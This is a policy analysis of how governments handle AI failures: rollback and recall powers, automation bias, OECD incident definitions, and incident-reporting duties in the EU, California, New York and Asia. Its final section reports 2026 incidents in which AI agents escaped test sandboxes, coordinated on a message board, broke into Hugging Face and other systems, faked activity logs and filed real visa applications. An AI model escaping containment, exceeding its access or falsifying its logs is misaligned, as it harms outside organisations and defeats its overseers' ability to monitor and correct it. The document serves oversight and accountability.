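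A provider can correct a system quickly when it runs the system on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found it excessively flattering. The company began restoring the earlier version within days. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarises the ministry's draft rules for high-impact AI, which include this kind of rollback. Rollback is possible only if the provider has kept the old version and the surrounding services still work with it.

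According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that suspects that an AI system poses a risk evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach, orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market or have it recalled. The measure stands unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice.

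If the hiring tool makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 5 percent of them wrong, it would make about 150 more mistakes before the maximum deadline of fifteen working days. Authorities can set a shorter deadline, and the deployer's own duty to suspend use should take effect sooner.

In October 2023, California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. Two weeks later, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The department could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate, which most AI systems do not.

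None of these cases arose under the AI Act. The power in Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but an authority must find a breach to use it. Most requirements for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an authority can use the power against a prohibited practice but would struggle to use it against a hiring tool that is merely unreliable.

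### Why the clause is hard to apply

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can delete the original file, publish a corrected version and warn users, but nobody can recall the existing copies, which will keep working. The AI Act still covers a high-risk system built on such a model, so an employer that uses one for hiring must suspend it if it presents a risk. A person who runs the same model for purely personal use has no such duty, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts that use from deployers' obligations.

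Publishing weights therefore needs more caution than launching an online service. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers, monitor it there, and publish the weights only after a period without serious problems. This would delay the benefits of open models. For example, a hospital with its own copy can keep running a tested version after the developer has switched to another.

The same hospital may come to depend so heavily on its copy that it cannot safely switch it off. The American rules allow for such dependence. An agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that does not follow the minimum practices, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Publication limits abuse, but the rule still favours agencies that have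 let themselves become dependent on a system.

Agencies need to prevent this before deployment. Régis and Martin-Bariteau argue in *Governing with AI* that the results of AI in government depend less on the technology's sophistication than on factors such as vendors' power and planning for resilience. OMB asks agencies to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in. An agency could also practise working without the system for a day each year, since an untested fallback may fail when people need it.

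People who work with a system also tend to defer to its output, which is called automation bias. The AI Act requires providers to help operators stay aware of this bias, but awareness does not remove it. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. A recruiter using a tool that is right 98 percent of the time sees about 49 sound decisions for every faulty one and has little reason to keep checking.

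An authority can check the records for signs that reviewers defer to the tool. A recruiter who reviews 500 of these decisions should come across about ten errors, so one who has never overridden the tool has almost certainly missed some. Employers can also insert cases with known faults and count how many the reviewers catch. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. Better evidence includes a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

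### Limiting damage from failures nobody predicted

Monitoring works best for failures that someone thought to measure. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, argue that governments often cannot estimate how likely or severe AI harms will be, because there is little past evidence and models change quickly. Waiting for conclusive data may mean acting too late. Writing in a personal capacity on the OECD's AI policy site, they present a guide that recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the capacity to adapt.

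The hiring tool shows why this can work without a forecast. If an unforeseen fault makes 20 percent of its decisions wrong, an employer that uses it for 1,000 decisions a week will make about 200 mistakes before a weekly alarm sounds. An employer that starts with 100 decisions a week will make about 20. The smaller sample makes the alarm less sensitive, but an error rate that high will almost always set it off. Gradual release, narrow permissions and a working fallback all limit damage without anyone having to predict the fault.

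One objection to this advice is that every fallback and every slow launch costs money, and a government cannot know how much protection is enough without some estimate of the risk. Governments should probably start with measures that cost little compared with the harm they could prevent, such as keeping the previous version of a model ready to restore. A harder objection is that resilience can let developers release poorly tested systems while hospitals, schools and employers pay to prepare for the failures. Governments can avoid some of this by placing each duty on whoever controls the relevant step, so providers would be responsible for gradual release and rollback, and deployers for the fallback.

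Limiting damage also depends on having time to react. This approach suits a hiring tool, because its mistakes accumulate over weeks and an employer can often correct them by reconsidering applicants. It offers much less protection against a failure that immediately does irreversible harm, or against a dangerous model whose weights are already public. In those cases, prevention before release remains the main defence, even though nobody can calculate the risk precisely.

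## Defining incidents and setting reporting duties

Monitoring inside one company does not warn others that run the same model, so some governments also require reports to the authorities. Such a duty must first define which events count. The OECD has produced a definition, a standard reporting form and a public database of cases.

### The OECD's definitions and reporting form

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, separate actual harm from potential harm. In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

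- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards. A serious incident involves a death or a severe form of the harms that define an incident, such as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, that is an incident, but the same fault is a hazard if the vendor finds it in an update before release.

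The definition of an incident is broad enough to include psychological harm, damage to a company's reputation, deliberate misuse, and the training of a model on proprietary material. It also covers a series of events, so many small harms, such as unfair rejections in hiring, can add up to a serious incident. This breadth suits a database meant for learning, but a law that required a report of every such event would overwhelm the authority receiving the reports. The OECD leaves each country to decide which events to cover and what counts as serious. Countries have not agreed on this, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

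The reporting form followed a year later. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including an independent incident database and the OECD's portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 fill gaps.

Seven of the 29 questions are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the event, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and the type of harm. Optional questions cover the industry, the people affected, the system's degree of autonomy, the action taken and the steps needed to reproduce the problem. Reporters can also tag the OECD principles involved, including robustness, digital security and safety, so a government could use the form to count failures under Principle 1.4.

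The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the company behind it are optional on the form. This makes sense for members of the public, who may not know these details, but a regulator that copied the form unchanged could receive a valid report without learning which product to investigate. Perset and colleagues expect authorities to make more of the questions mandatory where their circumstances require it. A national form for providers should require the system's name and version.

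### A monitor built on news reports

The OECD builds its database of AI incidents and hazards from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events that involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write the summary and record the country, severity and type of harm. Finally, the software compares the new case with the ten most similar entries to avoid counting it twice.

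Collecting incidents from news reports is cheap and fast, and it doesn't depend on companies disclosing their own failures. But an event can enter the database only if a news outlet covers it. A robotaxi crash in San Francisco will produce dozens of articles, but no one will write about an employer that discovers its hiring tool underrates women and quietly replaces it. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of cases.

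The 150,000 daily articles are in English, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, so harm in countries with little English-language press is likely to be under-represented. Editorial priorities also affect which risks are reported. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared English-language coverage in six countries and found that the mix of AI risks covered differed between countries and, in the United States, between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

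Counts are even harder to interpret. The methodology page gives the number of incidents and hazards found each day as around 10 in one passage and 30 in another. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and later coverage will probably appear as a separate case, so a long scandal can count several times. According to *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a 2026 conference talk on the OECD's system, the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI news events is stable. The increase may therefore reflect more reporting on AI, more use of it, or both, and does not show that AI systems are becoming less safe.

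The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the cases into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others. A theme's share of coverage can fall while the harm continues, because editors have lost interest in it. The monitor is useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of harm, but a government that wants to know how often systems fail needs reports from the companies that run them. The OECD is developing a way for anyone to submit cases directly, which would help, but submission would still be voluntary.

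### Four sets of reporting duties

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | A list close to California's |
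| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | State Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| General deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
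| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 10 days for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Start | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products | Underlying duty since August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

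The reporting duty in Article 73 has no practical effect until the classification of high-risk systems applies, because until then there is no high-risk system to report on. The 2026 amendment postponed the chapter that defines those systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so read alone it already applies, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as its start date. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page from Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028, in line with the postponement. The exemption for older systems also covers reporting, so a vendor that first sold its hiring tool to private employers before December 2027 need not report an incident until it significantly changes the tool's design.

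The OECD aligned its definition of a serious incident with the one then proposed for the AI Act, but the OECD's also covers serious harm to communities and serious breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, which the Act does not name. The Act is broader on fundamental rights, because it includes any infringement of laws that protect them, while the OECD requires a "serious" breach. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows the Act's criterion to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Under this reading, the vendor of a hiring tool would have to report systematic discrimination but not a single unfair rejection.

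An AI system can cause the harm indirectly. The draft guidance treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, even if a person made the final decision. For example, a doctor might rely on a faulty analysis of a scan. The guidance excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors. The Act required final guidance by August 2025, but the Latvian central bank still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendment.

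California's list is much narrower. It consists of:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

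A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The harm must come from a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out largely unsupervised, or the model's escape from control. Deception is the only listed event that a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed.

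**Who reports, and to whom.** A European deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that a provider counts as unreachable if it fails to answer within 24 hours. Employers and hospitals therefore have good reason to get an emergency contact from a vendor before using its system. California and New York place the duty on developers alone, although California also accepts reports from the public.

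In the EU, the provider normally reports to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred. Under the amendment published by the Council of the EU, reports on systems that the AI Office supervises go to that office, which passes the information to the state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company with a representative in Ireland provides such a system and it harms someone in Poland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority but doesn't have to inform the Polish one. It should inform both.

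Other laws take precedence for some products. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries. The same limit applies to providers of listed systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to its own regulation, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent reporting rules to that regulation.

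The European reporting deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident or, if someone has died, as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later, which makes a two-day deadline workable. The code of practice adds updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that.

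New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, while California's 15-day period starts at discovery. California's 24-hour warning goes to a suitable law-enforcement or public-safety agency, which makes sense because these agencies can respond to an emergency.

A provider that replaces a faulty model within the hour may protect users but destroy evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authority before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft guidance counts overwriting training data and modifying logs as such alterations. A provider can usually protect users and preserve the evidence by saving a copy of the model and its logs before restoring an earlier version.

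**Public disclosure.** Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to publish incident reports. National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report and notify the Commission immediately, but other companies that use the same model may never be told about the incident. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and requires its Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in January 2027. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful would often reveal which company it concerned.

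The Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop a court or regulator from using the facts in it. Employees have firmer protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they warn the authorities of a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

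Penalties for failing to report are uneven. The AI Act itself sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 73, so national law determines the penalty. For systems under the AI Office, however, the amendment allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching any provision. In California, all frontier developers must report, but only large ones face the penalty of up to a million dollars.

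### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of frontier models to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident to the ministry. A separate Korean law on information networks gives online service providers 24 hours to report a cyber intrusion. Japan imposes no duty to report AI incidents. Its government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and expects companies to co-operate.

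China has no general reporting regime for AI incidents either, but two other sets of rules cover some of them. Since November 2025, network operators have had four hours to report a cybersecurity incident above a set level of severity, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Under rules from 2023, providers of generative AI that find illegal content must stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities, with no fixed deadline.

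### A death and a theft

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 an ambulance service finds that its dispatch software ranked an emergency call as low priority and the caller died. The software was first sold in January 2028, is a high-risk system under the AI Act and is not a medical device. The ambulance service must immediately tell the provider and the authority. The provider must report as soon as it suspects that the ranking contributed to the death. If it learned of the death on 1 March, it must report by 11 March at the latest.

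If the ambulance service tells the provider only on 5 March, the deadline is less certain. Under Article 73, the ten days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but the article does not specify when the deployer's knowledge counts. A cautious provider will still report by 11 March. If the software runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and that model's developer has signed the code of practice, the developer must also report within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

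The frontier laws in California and New York would not require a report of the same death, because it falls far below their threshold for a catastrophe and ranking a call wrongly is not a loss of control over the software. In South Korea, the ministry could investigate, but the law would not require anyone to report the death to it.

Suppose that on the same day a frontier developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its best model, but nobody has used the copy yet. In the OECD's terms this is a serious hazard, because the thief could plausibly use the model to cause grave harm. A developer that signed the EU code must report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March. The code also covers cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside system.

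A company that did not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, such as Meta, still has to report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the AI Act. But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm an AI system has caused, so the theft of a model's weights may not qualify on its own. The clearest European duty to report stolen weights is therefore in the code, which is voluntary.

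California doesn't require a report on the theft of model weights until the theft results in death or bodily injury. Its 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to events already on the list of reportable incidents. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered stolen weights whenever the theft showed a higher risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the text close to California's, so New York would probably not receive a report either. General law may fill some of this gap. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, so investors could learn of stolen weights before any state's AI office does.

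A legislature could correct this by removing the condition of death or injury from the clause on model weights. A warning is most useful to the authorities before a stolen model has hurt anyone.

### What crash reports reveal

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies initially had one day to report the most serious crashes. In 2025, the agency extended the deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes.

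The order produced new information. In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. The agency could see which systems kept appearing in the reports and ask for more details. It drew partly on such reports when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, an inquiry that led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023.

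The figures were much less useful for comparing companies. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, about 70 percent. But Tesla's cars transmit data after a crash, while many other manufacturers learn of crashes only if a customer or the police tell them. This makes a company that monitors its products well look worse than one that doesn't.

The reports also omitted the distance driven. Suppose one manufacturer reports 100 crashes over a billion miles and another reports 10 over 50 million. The first has ten times as many crashes but half the crash rate, 0.1 per million miles against 0.2. Without the mileage, a reader would draw the wrong conclusion. AI incident reports have the same weakness. The OECD's form has an optional question on how widely a system is deployed, but none on how many times people used it. A regulator could ask providers to file usage figures once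 a year, separately from any incident, and calculate incident rates itself.

Mandatory reports can also leave out the most important fact. When Cruise reported its October 2023 robotaxi crash to NHTSA, it omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could establish what had happened because there was video of the crash and the agency had the power to demand it. Reporting duties are of limited value if the authority cannot check the reports. For AI, checking them requires access to logs and to the version of the model that failed.

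### How much to report

The case for broad reporting is that harmless failures often have the same causes as harmful ones and are much more common, so even very incomplete reporting of them can give an earlier warning than complete reporting of serious harm. Suppose a fault in the dispatch software leads to serious harm once in every 100 times it occurs. An authority that hears only about serious harm will learn of the fault after 100 occurrences on average. If staff report one occurrence in five, whether or not anyone is hurt, the authority will learn of it after about five.

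In aviation, the US space agency NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe situations from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. NASA removes the names and cannot punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. This gives people a reason to report mistakes they would otherwise hide from the regulator.

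A broad duty, however, can make important reports harder to find. The European Commission's draft guidance includes misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, though only those that cause serious harm are reportable. A hiring tool that makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 2 percent of them wrong produces about 1,000 misclassifications a year. If 500 employers use the tool, reporting every error would give the authority about half a million reports a year. Twenty officials who each read 20 reports a day would get through fewer than 90,000 a year. The Commission likewise describes the seriousness test as a filter against information that requires no action.

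Vague terms add to the burden, because a company that cannot tell what is reportable will report too much or too little. DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined. The draft guidance does not always help, since it treats property damage as serious if the property is no longer usable and the damage exceeds 5 percent of the purchase price. For a car that cost 30,000 euros, a repair costing slightly more than 1,500 euros could be enough.

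Fear of liability is harder to deal with because clearer wording does not remove it. A report can give a claimant's lawyers a starting point, and a company that expects this may investigate less or write less down. Most deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a failure, so a company that avoids looking for failures also avoids the duty to report them. Reporting therefore depends on a separate duty to monitor, under which failing to look is itself a breach. Keeping reports confidential also helps, but it prevents other users from learning from the failure unless the authority publishes the cause without naming the company.

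*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with standardised content for all three. This combination is more promising than a single threshold for every event. Companies would have to report severe harm, while staff could report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot issue fines. Citizens could report harm that a company has missed or concealed, though a rejected applicant, for example, will rarely know that an AI system was responsible.

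The right threshold also depends on the kind of system. Errors in hiring are frequent and an employer can often correct them, so an authority would learn more from periodic totals than from individual reports. The argument for narrow reporting is much weaker for frontier models. Only a few companies train them, thefts of weights and losses of control should be rare enough for officials to read every report, and the resulting harm may be irreversible. Requiring companies to report these events before anyone is hurt would be a small burden.

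## How the reporting duties fared in the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests of the agents. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no injuries have come to light and most of the attacks exposed no personal data. The break-ins were still the first serious test of the reporting duties in California and the EU, because an authority would want to hear of such failures before one does real damage.

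### Who found out, and when

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and searched for the test's answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

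KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to an OpenAI test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the break-in to 11 July and OpenAI's first alert to 19 July. That alert concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had attacked after breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the two events on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and went public on 21 July.

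OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet from environments that should have prevented both. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff closed one of the routes they had used. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back online. The managers who handled the outage had not understood the significance of the message board.

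On 30 July, Anthropic began disclosing cases in which its Claude models had attacked outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had described four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Google was less forthcoming about its Gemini model, which hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

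The Australian case was the worst handled. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to report it, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The government did not learn of the breach until September. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

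Some of the incidents were not hacks. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Case | Agent acted | Developer noticed | Developer told those affected |
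|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 or 21 July |
| Medicare portal | June | About August | September |
| Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

Legal reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one. At Hugging Face and in Philadelphia, most of the delay came before the developer had noticed anything. Better monitoring would have helped in both cases, but replacing a 15-day deadline with a 72-hour one would have made little difference. A deadline would have helped in Australia, where OpenAI knew about the incident for a month without disclosing it.

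### Whether the law required a report

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". An office spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm far greater than the attack caused, so only the clause on deception might apply.

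When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, the non-profit METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to show. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but this test measured hacking skill, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the attack caused limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, and a regulator could reasonably have taken that as evidence of increased risk.

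Arnold and Llerena's more important objection is that a company often cannot tell whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated, even though a report is meant to start that investigation. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition in laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met the definition.

The EU came closer to requiring a report. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the case was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure, because the attack killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably caused no other harm on the Act's list. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are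 not binding. OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which also covers such breaches, so its position was clearer than a non-signatory's.

The AI Act also may not apply to these tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers have contested the Act's reach on these grounds, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Their argument is strongest for the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The opposing argument is that a test is no longer confined to the laboratory once it reaches someone else's servers. But legislators wrote the exception for real-world testing with planned trials in mind, so a court could rule either way. If the exemption does apply, the Act will not cover the most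 capable models while only their developers have them.

Elsewhere there was little law to apply. According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report break-ins by their agents, and the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when software acts on its own. Australia had dropped its proposed AI guardrails in 2025, and its data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the data, not the intruder, to report a breach.

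GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a think tank on AI policy, says the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the victims and government evaluators. GovAI takes this as a sign of gaps in the reporting rules. That doesn't quite follow for California, where the public would not have seen a report even if a company had filed one. Reports there go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

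### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses. OpenAI had a near miss to report by late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a report then would have given an authority time to ask how the agents had got online. But OpenAI's managers did not recognise the near miss, so they could not have reported it. The duty would need a simple trigger that an engineer could apply without judging how serious the event was, such as any unauthorised internet access by a model under test.

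GovAI also recommends covering incidents during training, testing and internal use, and the cases support this more strongly than anything else in the brief. The attacks by Claude, by Gemini and by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face all happened during tests, and OpenAI's agents first left one another messages during training. California receives only limited information about these stages. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, it receives confidential summaries of any assessments that large developers make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum content, companies have a reason to assess less. An outside laboratory ran the Gemini test, so a law would also have to specify whether the laboratory or the developer reports.

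**Independent investigation.** After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, on terms that OpenAI set. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. This period began a month after OpenAI's staff first noticed the message board and ended six days before the July alert, so it left out the events most relevant to what the company knew and when. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that existing state laws do not require them. Illinois will require an annual independent audit, but an audit of a company's general practice cannot replace an inquiry into a particular failure.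 The evaluators now stationed inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the investigating, but they would still need the companies' consent.

**Attribution.** OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. A label on the agent's messages could have told the Philadelphia police where their tip came from. Labels would help less with agents that behave like intruders, such as OpenAI's, which OpenAI (2026) found had used other people's credentials and relayed traffic through an account on another service. In such cases the developer's own records are more useful, and OpenAI needed only about a day to make the connection once it looked.

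OpenAI's handling of the July outage supports GovAI's call for rules on what data developers must keep. OpenAI wiped the message board when it rebuilt the affected service, before the people in charge understood what the board was. Enough records survived for the company to reconstruct messages from as early as May, but it had no legal duty to keep them. The faked activity logs raise a further problem, since a rule on keeping logs is of little use if the agents can edit them.

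To encourage candid, early reports, GovAI would pilot safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection when they report. The cases show why a company might want this protection. OpenAI published a long technical report and California sued it, citing some of the company's own disclosures, while Google had kept quiet until a newspaper called. NASA's aviation scheme sets a useful limit by protecting people who report promptly but not those who commit crimes. An AI version could bar an authority from using the report as evidence but still let it investigate the conduct. It should not protect a company that reports one incident and conceals others.

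**Repairs and shared lessons.** GovAI lastly recommends that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check the fixes, and that the whole industry learn from them. After the July outage, OpenAI closed one route and resumed testing, and the agents soon found another. An outside check on whether the agents could still get online might have delayed the restart. After the Hugging Face attack, companies and researchers shared lessons voluntarily. Hugging Face published a 23-page account, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI and METR followed with their own. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely. Published lessons also take time to change practice. Anthropic's model was still filing visa applications in August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems.

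### Washington's demand and the voluntary practices

In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to report any incident involving their models immediately and to repair the damage quickly. This demand has no clear basis in statute, so for now it relies on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government. Hoefer reports that a few days later, at its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia had already signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits.

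The day after the meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. They define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that undermines its operator's limits on the task or means of human oversight, even if it affects nobody outside the company. An event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident counts as a near miss. Deception of the agent by an outsider, for example through prompt injection, does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

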